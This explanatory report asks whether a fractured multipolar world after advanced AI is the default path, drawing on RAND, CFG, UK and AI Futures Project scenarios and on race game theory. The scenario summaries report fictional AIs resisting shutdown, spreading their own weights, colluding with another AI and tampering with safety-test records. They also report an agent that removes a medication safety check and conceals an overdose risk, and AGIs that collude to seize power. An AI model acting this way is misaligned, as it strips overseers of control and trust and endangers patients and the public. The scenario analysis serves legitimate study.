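# A fractured world after advanced AI: why it might be the default, and what coordinated alternatives would require

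## What is meant by a fractured world and a default trajectory

A fractured world is a possible outcome of developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in which several powers hold advanced AI, none dominates the others, no common rules effectively bind them, and this condition lasts. A power here usually means a state together with the companies on its territory, and the two that matter most in 2026 are the United States and China. Researchers and commentators disagree about whether a fractured world is the default trajectory, meaning what will happen unless the main powers make a large joint effort to prevent it. Some expect a single state to overpower the rest, or AI to escape human control. Others think a world of many AI powers would be acceptable.

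A fractured world has several centres of power and no common rules among them. The term is not established, and people who describe much the same condition use other words for it. García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, has the closest wording, with "fracture" and "rival technology blocs". *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*, an Associated Press story in Business Standard, uses "AI blocs", and Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, uses "bipolar" to describe the race. The Jakarta Post's *Super Intelligence, anarchy, and the next Cold War* (2026) uses "anarchy", which scholars of international relations use for the absence of any authority above states. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) uses "fragmented coexistence". These terms overlap but differ in meaning. A race is a contest that somebody may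 win, and two blocs may or may not have rules between them. *Multipolar* means only that there are several centres of power, with or without common rules.

The word "effectively" causes most of the difficulty in the definition. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed at a meeting in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks contains the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Such an understanding may still be worth having, but it does not bind effectively, because neither government has shown that it could tell if the other broke it.

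Fracture also does not require the powers to separate. García-Herrero argues that governments can ring-fence the supply of hardware, but that software crosses borders too easily for a complete separation. Smaller states also keep ties to both sides. Business Standard reports that Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains, and about three weeks later became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. *High vs. Low AGI* describes a mixed case that is harder to classify, in which governments cooperate on transparency standards, and even on limited checks of commercial systems, while they build AI weapons in secret. That is probably still a fractured world, since the rules would leave out the systems that matter most.

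### Four outcomes and the concepts behind them

Two questions separate a fractured world from its main rivals: how many centres of power remain, and whether common rules bind them.

| Outcome | Centres of power | Common rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fractured world | Several | None that bind effectively |
| Coordinated order | Several, though they may share one AI project | Yes, with checks on compliance |
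| One dominant power | One | Only those the dominant power imposes |
| AI beyond human control | No human one; the AI systems may be one or many | None that people can enforce |

Scenario studies often consider only the number of centres of AI development. CFG's *The future of AI*, from a European think tank, sorts its scenarios by whether AI development is centralised or decentralised, and by how fast it proceeds. This puts a fractured world and a coordinated order in the same category.

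One power comes to dominate if it gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overpower all others. The forum essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* defines this as one nation being able to disable other countries' forces, including their nuclear arsenals, with minimal retaliation. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds an economic route. The labour of superintelligent systems might quickly make up more than 99% of the economy, and whoever controlled it might not need a war to dominate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says such an advantage could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". An ordinary lead is much smaller. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump,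 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, yet the United States still cannot dictate to China.

*Superintelligence* means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. It is stronger than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or beats people at most tasks. Since September 2026, however, the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind, so Bessent's remarks about military SI concern AI in general. Beijing "respects" the new name, according to The Jakarta Post, but has signalled no plan to use it.

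An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. In this loop, a model takes over some of the coding and experiments at an AI company, so the next model arrives sooner, takes over more of the work because it is better at it, and speeds up the model after that. The loop is complete with *recursive self-improvement*, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic, one of the leading US AI companies, wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point. The speed of the loop strongly affects how many powers remain. A head start of a few months might grow into a decisive strategic advantage if the loop is fast and rivals cannot copy the results, but several powers could stay close together if it is slow or if models leak and spread.

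People could also lose control of the AI, whoever builds it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats this as a separate risk from a rival state winning, and *AI National Security Scenarios* lists it separately from war between AI superpowers and tyranny by a single actor. Loss of control fits the two questions least well, because the remaining centres of power may not be human. There could also be more than one. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, three US companies are within a month of one another in AI development, and superhuman AIs compete for control. An observer who only counted centres of power could mistake that world for a fractured one.

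A coordinated order depends on *verification*, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Forethought explains the need for it with the prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating but both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did. If the United States and China agreed to develop AI slowly, each would be tempted to speed up and hope to get ahead before the other found out. A *covert project* is AI development that one party hides from the others in breach of an agreement. Forethought sees some reason for optimism because spying makes long concealment difficult. The two governments would therefore face the same choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation much easier to achieve.

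The obvious thing to check is *compute*, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. These chips come from few places (Forethought lists Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as home to essential or semi-essential parts of the supply chain), and the plants that make them are slow to build. Governments already use this to restrict access to chips. The most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is the H200, a second-tier chip from the US company Nvidia. Software is harder to check. Forethought doubts that governments could write enforceable laws to slow an intelligence explosion that runs on better software alone. This is a problem because that kind of explosion needs no new factories and would leave the least time to respond to a breach.

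A multipolar world is not necessarily fractured. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* includes a story in which the nuclear powers move all frontier AI development into one complex of data centres and agree on an inspection regime. No state dominates, so the world is multipolar, but it is not fractured because common rules bind everyone. In another story, the leading states keep one another at a similar level through "Mutually Assured AI Malfunction", a standoff in which each deters the others from seeking supremacy by threatening sabotage, until they sign a treaty. If the standoff lasted without a treaty, the result would be a fractured world.

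The difference affects how one reads published probabilities. The same essay gives multipolar outcomes about 25%, but every multipolar story in it ends in a shared project, a treaty or a voluntary surrender of power. The figure therefore does not estimate the chance of fracture, which the essay does not list among its stable outcomes. The difference also matters for arguments in favour of plurality. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* defends a world of many AI powers, ideally one that develops mechanisms to contain its own risks. A person could accept that argument and still think a fractured world would be a disaster.

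### Three senses of "default"

The *default trajectory* is the course events take if the main actors keep following their present incentives and make no large joint effort. This is narrower than ordinary usage, where "default" can mean the most probable outcome, the one that occurs if nobody intervenes, or the one that takes the least effort. People switch between these meanings, which can easily refer to different outcomes.

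The "default" outcome can mean the most probable one, taking into account the chance that governments step in, or it can mean what happens if nobody intervenes. The second kind of claim is conditional, and the speaker often hopes to make the condition false. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used the word in this second sense in a November 2026 essay quoted by VOA, which urged AI researchers to depart from the "default path" towards a handover of society to AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that we should not expect many of the challenges it lists to go well "by default", meaning without preparation. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who gives about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year "on the current development trajectory". He adds that people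 will probably need to slow the process down. If they do, his forecast will not have failed, because its condition will no longer hold.

The estimates in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* show that the senses of "default" can differ even within one person's view. Its author thinks the leading AI project is twice as likely to try for dominance as for a multipolar settlement. But the author expects three in four bids for dominance to end in existential catastrophe, so the most probable result overall is a catastrophe that nobody was aiming at (about 58%), while successful dominance gets only about 17%. A bid for dominance is also hardly the course of least effort, since it takes secrecy, haste and heavy spending on military research. In the comments, the author said the most likely single course was an AI takeover while nations were still trying to beat one another or failing to coordinate.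 The commenter replied that the essay had seemed to treat the upheaval it describes between nations as "the default future".

Least effort is also distinct from what happens without intervention, and a small piece of game theory helps here. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) two states each decide whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, and the best choice depends on the risk of catastrophe and on the gap between their capabilities. Under some values both states find it rational to pause, and a halt comes about although nobody has made a joint effort. Under others a race is the only stable outcome. There is also a region in which both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that the other will cheat. Racing takes less effort there, because it requires no trust. It need not be more probable, since that depends on how well the two governments signal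 their intentions. (In the remaining region the two states' positions are asymmetric.)

A person can believe that fracture is the default trajectory and still expect a treaty, if they think an accident will frighten governments into signing one. The absence of a treaty also doesn't prove that fracture will follow. *Keep The Future Human* also reasons from "our present course" but concludes that people lose control of AI. Anyone who predicts fracture because no large joint effort is coming still has to explain why neither a dominant power nor the AI systems take over first.

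### Frontier AI in late 2026

The question is pressing because the leading developers are closely matched and their systems now help to build their successors. Between 9 and 18 November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models and Alibaba of China launched its Qwen4-Max, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports. METR did not find AI yet capable of highly significant, fully autonomous work on the most important stages of training. Outsiders must take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind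 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who think the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the start of training for the company's next model by at least six weeks, which he called "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, as The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports. Anthropic's delay is unilateral and does not oblige its American or Chinese rivals to wait.

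## What daily life and world politics could look like after fracture

No country has lived in a fractured world with advanced AI, so any concrete picture of one has to come from scenarios, which are stories about the future with their assumptions written down. A scenario can show that an outcome is conceivable and what would have to be true for it to happen, but not how likely it is. Four sets of scenarios are detailed enough to use, and none includes probabilities.

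### How four teams built their scenarios

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) wrote eight scenarios for RAND, a US policy research organisation, in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They read the literature, drafted the scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign-policy thinkers, and revised them. They assume that AGI is possible and will be transformative. Their approach draws on assumption-based planning, in which planners list a plan's assumptions so that they can watch for signs of one failing.

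The team sorted its eight futures by whether one actor leads AGI development or several race closely, and by who gains: the United States, its adversaries, neither of them, or nobody because development stops. It chose futures for their large consequences rather than their likelihood, so the share that go badly is not a forecast. The team acknowledges that most of its interviewees were AI experts, who may have paid too little attention to causes outside the technology.

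Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe CFG's five scenarios year by year in *Advanced AI*, with two endings for each. They consulted experts and used morphological analysis, which means combining the possible values of the main uncertainties and discarding combinations that make no sense. Plateau, their clearest decentralised scenario, assumes that AI progress stalls in 2026, mainly because developers run out of high-quality training data. That assumption now looks unlikely, given the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. One of the scenario's endings is still useful, because it begins with a breakthrough that others quickly copy.

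The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also uses morphological analysis. The first edition, written in 2023, started from five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. The office removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to pick five. The new edition adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty and uses new evidence. Its scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK government because departments use them to test policies, so they are default trajectories in the conditional sense, at least for one country.

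AI Futures Project instead started from its earlier scenario, AI 2027, and changed a few inputs. In one ending of AI 2027, developers discover that an AI called Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals they did not intend, and Agent-4 lets them shut it down. In the new story, three US companies are nearly tied and Agent-4 resists shutdown. The author also made alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent, and both changes help the story end tolerably. He thinks the plot depends much more on fast AI progress than on the year 2027. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo found the events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but took them seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

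### Cold War 2 and the worlds next to it

The RAND scenario closest to a fractured world is Cold War 2. The United States and China both lead AI development and use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces. AI has removed the clear lead the United States once had over China, leaving the two roughly equal. Both governments use investment, infrastructure and partnerships to try to tie other countries to their own AGI. Taiwan and the South China Sea remain in dispute, and drones and autonomous aircraft, ships and submarines now operate in the region.

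In one scenario, two rival countries race to build AGI, and people widely fear that a miscalculation will start a war. Neither government slows down, because each thinks it cannot let the other get ahead. Each tries to keep AGI research and resources from the other, but both fail, and they end up with roughly equivalent AGI. By the end of the scenario, AI is transforming both societies, but the countries are still rivals, and their hostility leaves little room to cooperate on safety or on the disruption AI brings.

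Pavel and colleagues class this as a future that empowers US adversaries. They considered a separate category for futures in which both sides gain in proportion, but merged it into the others because such gains usually favour one side. Their grid therefore has no separate category for the purest form of a fractured world, and they judge the closest category by what the United States loses.

Cold War 2 assumes that AGI is accessible enough for China to build, and that it is so expensive that only states and large companies can build it. If the second assumption is wrong, the result is The Wild Frontier, in which advanced chips are easy to get, and models leak or turn out to be cheap to make. Companies, criminals and political radicals then run AGI too, and states lose power to all of them.

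The Corked Bottle keeps AGI expensive but adds a treaty. After an AI accident damages critical infrastructure, for example, governments agree to limit AGI and open their data centres to monitoring, but the United States and China both carry on in breach of the agreement. This is a borderline case of fracture. The treaty slows both countries and keeps AGI away from third parties, but inspection is patchy and each side rightly suspects the other. Unstable Pause, one of the CFG endings, is similar. A development pause leads to joint safety work, but by 2032 trust has eroded and safety itself divides the great powers.

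The first two RAND worlds could exist at the same time. The Government Office for Science expects a few large companies to keep control of the most advanced AI towards 2030, while many less advanced capabilities become cheap and widely available. If that is right, those who control the most advanced AI might be in a world like Cold War 2, while everyone else faces something closer to The Wild Frontier, though with weaker systems.

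| Scenario | Who holds advanced AI | What keeps the peace | What goes wrong | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War 2 (Pavel and colleagues) | The United States and China, about equally | A precarious military balance | Miscalculation; little cooperation on safety | No ending; the rivalry continues |
| The Wild Frontier (Pavel and colleagues) | Many states, companies and non-state groups | Nothing dependable | Malfunctions, crime and hostile states, all at once | States lose power and no new order replaces them |
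| The Corked Bottle (Pavel and colleagues) | The United States and China, in breach of a treaty | Patchy monitoring and fear of accidents | Both cheat | The treaty survives but could collapse |
| A Bright Winter (Özcan and colleagues) | Almost everyone, in modest form | AI gives nobody a decisive military edge | AI shares crash; cybercrime rises | AI is an ordinary tool by 2029 |
| Decentralised Mayhem (Özcan and colleagues) | A few companies, then anyone with a copy | Cyber defence within alliances | Mass hacking and disinformation | Constant vigilance by 2029 |
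| Open Frontier (Government Office for Science) | Many users and developers, after progress slows | Weak international cooperation | Security measures fail to contain many harms | The scenario stops in 2030 |
| Take-Off (Government Office for Science) | A small number of developers | Weak international cooperation | Misaligned systems; developers neglect safety in a race | The scenario stops in 2030 |
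| Competing AIs (AI Futures Project) | The United States, China, and governments that host a leaked AI | US restraint, then a bargain among the AIs | Crime, propaganda, a drone strike, nuclear threats | A treaty and later a US-led world government; two AIs get three quarters of space |

In most of these stories, rivals deploy AI before they can check it properly, and safety work suffers because they don't trust each other enough to share it. A Bright Winter avoids this only because AI stops improving. The agreement between the stories is weaker evidence than it looks, because the writers know one another's work. Pavel and colleagues cite AI 2027, and AI Futures Project thanks a reader who appears to be Daan Juijn, one of the CFG authors.

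The endings have much less in common, and none of them shows a fractured world that lasts for decades. Plateau stops in 2029 and Cold War 2 has no dates. In the story of competing AIs, governments sign a treaty less than two months after Agent-4 spreads around the world. The scenarios mostly don't address whether a fractured world could be stable.

### Military balance and crises

Changes in relative strength are more dangerous than equal strength, which does not cause a war in any of these stories. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* repeats an idea that goes back to Thucydides, that uneven growth shifts power between states and these shifts lead to war. Such shifts usually take decades, but with rapid AI progress they might take months. A government that matched its rivals in spring could believe by autumn that it was about to lose for good.

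Pavel and colleagues describe a case of this in a scenario called Mushroom Cloud Computing. The United States pulls ahead in AI and denies China advanced chips. China's leaders fear economic strangulation and permanent weakness, and decide to act while they still can, perhaps by threatening Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare this to Japan in 1941, whose government preferred war to decline under US sanctions. They add that China, unlike Japan then, has nuclear weapons and deep ties to the world economy, which might hold it back. In this scenario, China's leaders act because of what they believe AGI will bring, and that belief could be false.

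There is a little evidence that people reason this way. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe exercises in which participants recommended a US government response to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Players in an exercise risk nothing, so real officials may respond differently. But Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, identify the same belief as the driver of an all-out race, specifically the expectation that the winner's advantage would be overwhelming and lasting.

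War could also begin without anyone choosing it. In Cold War 2, both sides deploy weapons whose decisions are hard for people to follow, so a commander who sees an uncrewed vessel change course may not know whether it is attacking, malfunctioning or avoiding a rock. The danger depends partly on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Pavel and colleagues assume different answers in different scenarios. In their most hopeful scenario with several AGI developers, defensive uses keep pace with offensive ones and the military balance holds. In another, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, and the US government takes direct control of the technology.

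Data centres also become military targets. In the AI Futures Project story, an Iranian drone swarm strikes an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Iran calls the strike defensive, saying it slows an intelligence explosion that would leave other countries helpless. Russia and China warn that further US progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but, on the advice of its own AI, goes no further. The story would have ended very differently with a less cautious president or worse advice.

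### Trade and technology supply

Governments restrict chip sales to slow a rival, but whether this works varies by scenario. It works in Big AI, a scenario by Özcan and colleagues in which three US companies gain about 85% of the world market for advanced AI, and Chinese developers need months for training runs that take weeks in the United States. In Cold War 2, both sides try to hold each other back and both still get AGI. In The Wild Frontier, other manufacturers quickly learn to make the chips. Pavel and colleagues admit that it is unclear how much a technical lead is worth. A country close behind might get most of the benefits, unless it lacks the compute to catch up.

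Export controls also need allies, because the United States does not own the whole supply chain, and a quarrel among the allies could undo the controls. In the scenarios, failed controls lead to something like Cold War 2, which is tense but peaceful, while successful controls give the losing side a reason to fight, as in Mushroom Cloud Computing. Controls could still be the right policy, since a lead may also deter an attack, but judging them requires weighing the risk of war as well as how far they hold China back.

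For most people the effects would be less dramatic. In Authoritarian Advantage, a RAND scenario in which China gains most from AGI, the United States brings manufacturing home to avoid depending on Chinese suppliers. Production costs rise, growth falls, and relations suffer with allies that trade heavily with China. In countries that both powers court, choosing an AI supplier becomes a foreign policy decision. A hospital or tax office that had built its work around one bloc's AGI would presumably find it hard to switch.

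Competition also pushes companies to release products early. In the AI Futures Project story, executives who want more time for testing lose the argument to those who need revenue to pay for more computing power. A hospital network then asks an AI agent to update the software that dispenses medication. The agent removes a rarely triggered safety check to make the system faster, and four intensive-care patients die. The company later finds that the agent knew about the overdose risk and did not mention it. The pressure in this story comes from competition between companies inside the United States, not from fracture. Fracture would make that pressure harder to remove, because a government could order its own companies to wait but not foreign ones.

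### Crime and sabotage

The most detailed account of crime is Decentralised Mayhem, the darker ending of Plateau. It begins when a company makes a breakthrough in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Rivals hire away its researchers and learn how it was done. Four months later another US company has a comparable model and releases its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run a copy. The company leaves out the software that turns the model into a reliable agent, and adds protections against retraining it for harmful purposes. Volunteers soon rebuild the software, and by December 2027 a research group has broken the protections without making the model less capable.

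Hackers then use uncensored copies to automate their attacks. The agents overwhelm weakly protected systems because there are so many of them, even though they are not especially clever. Professional gangs grow, and lone criminals gain tools they could not have built themselves. Retailers, logistics networks and local governments suffer ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's data until it pays. Small companies buy protection from AI companies and resent it, because they blame the industry for creating the threat.

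In the story, fracture also gives criminals safe places to work from, because the leading blocs often ignore attacks on their rivals. The United States, the European Union and China eventually pass matching laws against publishing the weights of very large models, but by then nobody can recall the copies already in circulation. The laws also complicate the picture of fracture, since rivals who agree on almost nothing else adopt a common rule within months of being frightened by the same thing.

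The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* also lists physical and cyber attacks by rogue actors among the main risks of AI. But wide access to AI could help defenders too. In their most hopeful scenario, Pavel and colleagues assume that it gives society cheaper and better ways to fight back against cyberattacks, and in A Bright Winter large companies and essential services have strong AI defences. Each team assumes an answer and works out what follows, rather than deriving it from evidence about attack and defence. Whether AI would help attackers or defenders more therefore remains open, and that question probably matters most for ordinary people in a fractured world.

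### AI agents that cross borders

Most of the AI Futures Project plot happens because a country's shutdown order applies only within its borders. Agent-4, an American AI, expects its developers to discover its real goals, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and persuades the leading Chinese AI to cooperate with it. The US president later orders every American copy shut down, and China freezes its copies too, but Agent-4 has already sent its weights to computers elsewhere. In November 2027 it publishes them on every platform it can reach and writes to political leaders in several dozen countries, offering to put them on an equal footing with the United States.

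The offer appeals to governments that fear being left behind and have no good AI of their own. More than a dozen accept, each for reasons that make sense on their own. Agent-4 makes itself more necessary by helping criminal groups and terrorists, then helping the police catch them. As tensions rise, many governments also let it direct drones and missiles. Where they refuse, it hacks their military software. Under common rules, governments would have had good reason to turn the offer down, since others would have checked their data centres and punished them for hosting the AI.

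The story requires several things to go wrong together. Agent-4 has to be hostile to human aims, far better than people at hacking, and able to stop anyone from retraining it, and it has to find another AI willing to cooperate. Pavel and colleagues make similar assumptions in The AGI Coup, where AGIs collude and take power. They cite early research suggesting that language models could collude, but say their scenario goes well beyond what anyone has demonstrated. The Wild Frontier describes a milder version that requires much less to go wrong. People give AI systems tasks too complicated for anyone to check, and some of those systems damage infrastructure without any plan.

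### Public information

Most of the scenarios include false news in some form. In Decentralised Mayhem, disinformation spreads on social media until people lose trust in digital news. Younger people adapt, while older people feel increasingly shut out. In Authoritarian Advantage, disinformation weakens public trust in the United States, while China and other authoritarian governments use AI to track dissidents and control what people read. Pavel and colleagues think AGI might also give dictators the honest advice that their subordinates are too frightened to give.

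A fractured world could also lose the ability to settle whether an AI is safe. In the AI Futures Project story, the US government orders two AIs to test each other for hidden hostile goals. One of them, Agent-4, tampers with its own records and attacks the other AI's, and human scientists cannot tell for certain which AI to believe. The government shuts Agent-4 down anyway. Another AI quietly steers Chinese experts toward suspecting that Agent-4 was shut down for refusing to serve American dominance. China's leaders accept this easily because it fits their existing view of the United States. Tens of thousands of disguised online accounts then spread the idea to other countries.

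This could happen without any deceptive AI. If each bloc tests its own systems and publishes only what suits it, outsiders have no neutral results to rely on, and a real warning looks much like propaganda. The shared alarm that leads to a treaty in The Corked Bottle would then be hard to create.

### Countries without their own AI

Most countries will not build the most advanced AI themselves. The Government Office for Science expects spheres of influence led by the United States and China, and thinks outcomes for other countries will depend on their access to technology, their partnerships, and how well they operate in a fragmented system. In its scenario Transformation Economy, AI displaces many workers while most of the profits go abroad, which makes it hard for a government to tax those profits to support people who have lost their jobs.

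Dependence also weakens a government's control over its own laws. In Silicon Blackmail, an ending of Big AI, the European Union tries to tighten its data protection rules. The dominant US companies warn that they may have to reduce their service or leave, and European businesses say that losing AI could eliminate millions of jobs. The EU waters down the rules. This scenario depicts American corporate dominance, whereas a fractured world would also have a Chinese supplier. That could give European governments bargaining power, unless they had already tied themselves too closely to one side.

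The AI Futures Project story shows how such bargaining might go. To keep other countries away from Agent-4, the United States sets aside 15% of its AI computing power for those that let American auditors inspect their large data centres, and opens its own to them in return. Its closest allies also get votes on some decisions, including any that might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. Although these terms are generous by the standards of great-power politics, Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan are among those that refuse, because they would remain dependent on a service that Washington controls.

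Countries can avoid both suppliers by running open-weight models on their own machines. In Decentralised Mayhem, European governments favour this because it keeps sensitive data at home and helps public services cope with ageing populations and rising health costs. For these reasons, they decline to restrict the model that hackers later use to attack European towns and businesses.

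## The view that fracture is the path of least effort

A fractured world can come about without anyone agreeing to it, so no party can prevent it just by refusing. The United States, China and the leading AI companies only have to carry on as they are, each for its own reasons. A coordinated framework requires much more, because several governments that distrust one another must accept limits at about the same time and then keep accepting them. If one important party refuses, the framework can fail.

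Some leaders of AI companies share this view. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard when the rivals want the same thing.

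Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control would be "extremely unstable". He reasoned that governments will take a safety treaty seriously only once they believe in superintelligence, but they will then also think that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind for good, which would tempt them to break the treaty. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes this argument in order to reject it. The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, similarly says that a unilateral US moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. It points to Alibaba, which has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

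### When racing is the best reply

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this reasoning as a simple game between two countries. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The normal pace is restraint only in a weak sense, since neither country stops. The game assumes that one of them will get AGI first.

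The country that develops the technology first receives a payoff *A*. The other can still adopt the technology, so it receives a smaller payoff *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

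Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2, *x* is one quarter and *c* is 1. A country that races alone wins three quarters of the time. Its expected payoff is 7, which is 7.5 from winning plus 0.5 from losing, minus the cost of 1. Each cell below gives the US payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| Shared cost of 1 | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
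| **United States races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

The United States gains by racing whatever China does. Its payoff is 7 instead of 6 if China holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if China races. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 5, although both would have got 6 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to hold back does not help on its own.

The game changes if the shared cost rises to 3 and everything else stays the same.

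| Shared cost of 3 | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Racing against a restrained rival now yields 5, less than the 6 from mutual restraint, so neither side wants to break mutual restraint once it exists. But racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, since 3 is better than 1. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. Game theorists call this an *assurance game* or a stag hunt. With these numbers, the United States does better by restraining if it thinks China is more than two thirds likely to do the same.

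The switch happens where *c* equals the extra payoff from the better chance of winning that racing brings, which is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), or 2 in this example. Above that point, the minimum probability of restraint that each side must expect from the other is this gain divided by *c*. If the cost is 4, each side needs to think the other is at least 50% likely to hold back, and if it is 10, at least 20%. Governments that fear the outcome more therefore need less trust to hold back. Greater fear never removes the bad outcome, though, because in this model a single racer is enough to bring the whole cost on both countries. A government that expects its rival to race cannot avoid the danger by holding back, and would also lose the race.

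So a weaker version of the claim about least effort holds in the assurance game. Two governments that are already racing will keep racing until something changes both sides' expectations at about the same time.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends it, so the countries also care about what they earn along the way. With the numbers from the first table, and with each country committed to one pace throughout, a 10% chance of AGI per round makes restraint stable as long as it earns a country about 0.11 more per round than racing alone would. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to earn 1 more per round. The temptation to cheat therefore grows as AGI gets closer. Restraint probably would not earn more anyway, since companies that release better models sooner usually bring in more revenue. A threat to punish cheating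 by racing forever afterwards can help, but only if each government can tell that the other has cheated.

### How competition reduces safety

In these tables the danger is a fixed loss. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the danger as depending on how much safety the competitors give up. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

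A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 minus *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. The maximum capability µ determines how much a team can gain from recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which is a large advantage if capabilities differ by at most half a point but a very small one if they can differ by ten.

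Armstrong and colleagues worked out the stable choice of safety in three situations: when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own; when each team knows only its own; and when everyone knows everything. With µ at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Competitors | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
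| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing enmity never makes the outcome worse, but adding teams usually does. More teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters far more than risk-taking. If µ is 10 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams gamble in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

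The result on information is less intuitive. Suppose everyone knows that the leader is 0.3 points ahead of the runner-up and enmity is 1. The leader will cut its safety to 0.3 and accept a 70% risk of disaster, since a higher level would tempt the runner-up to overtake it. Teams that cannot see how close they are have no such reason to cut corners. (When both enmity and µ are low, however, it can be safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only its own capability.)

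This is discouraging for a world with several hostile powers that spy on one another. But the model ends when one team finishes, so on its own it leads to a single winner or a disaster, not fracture.

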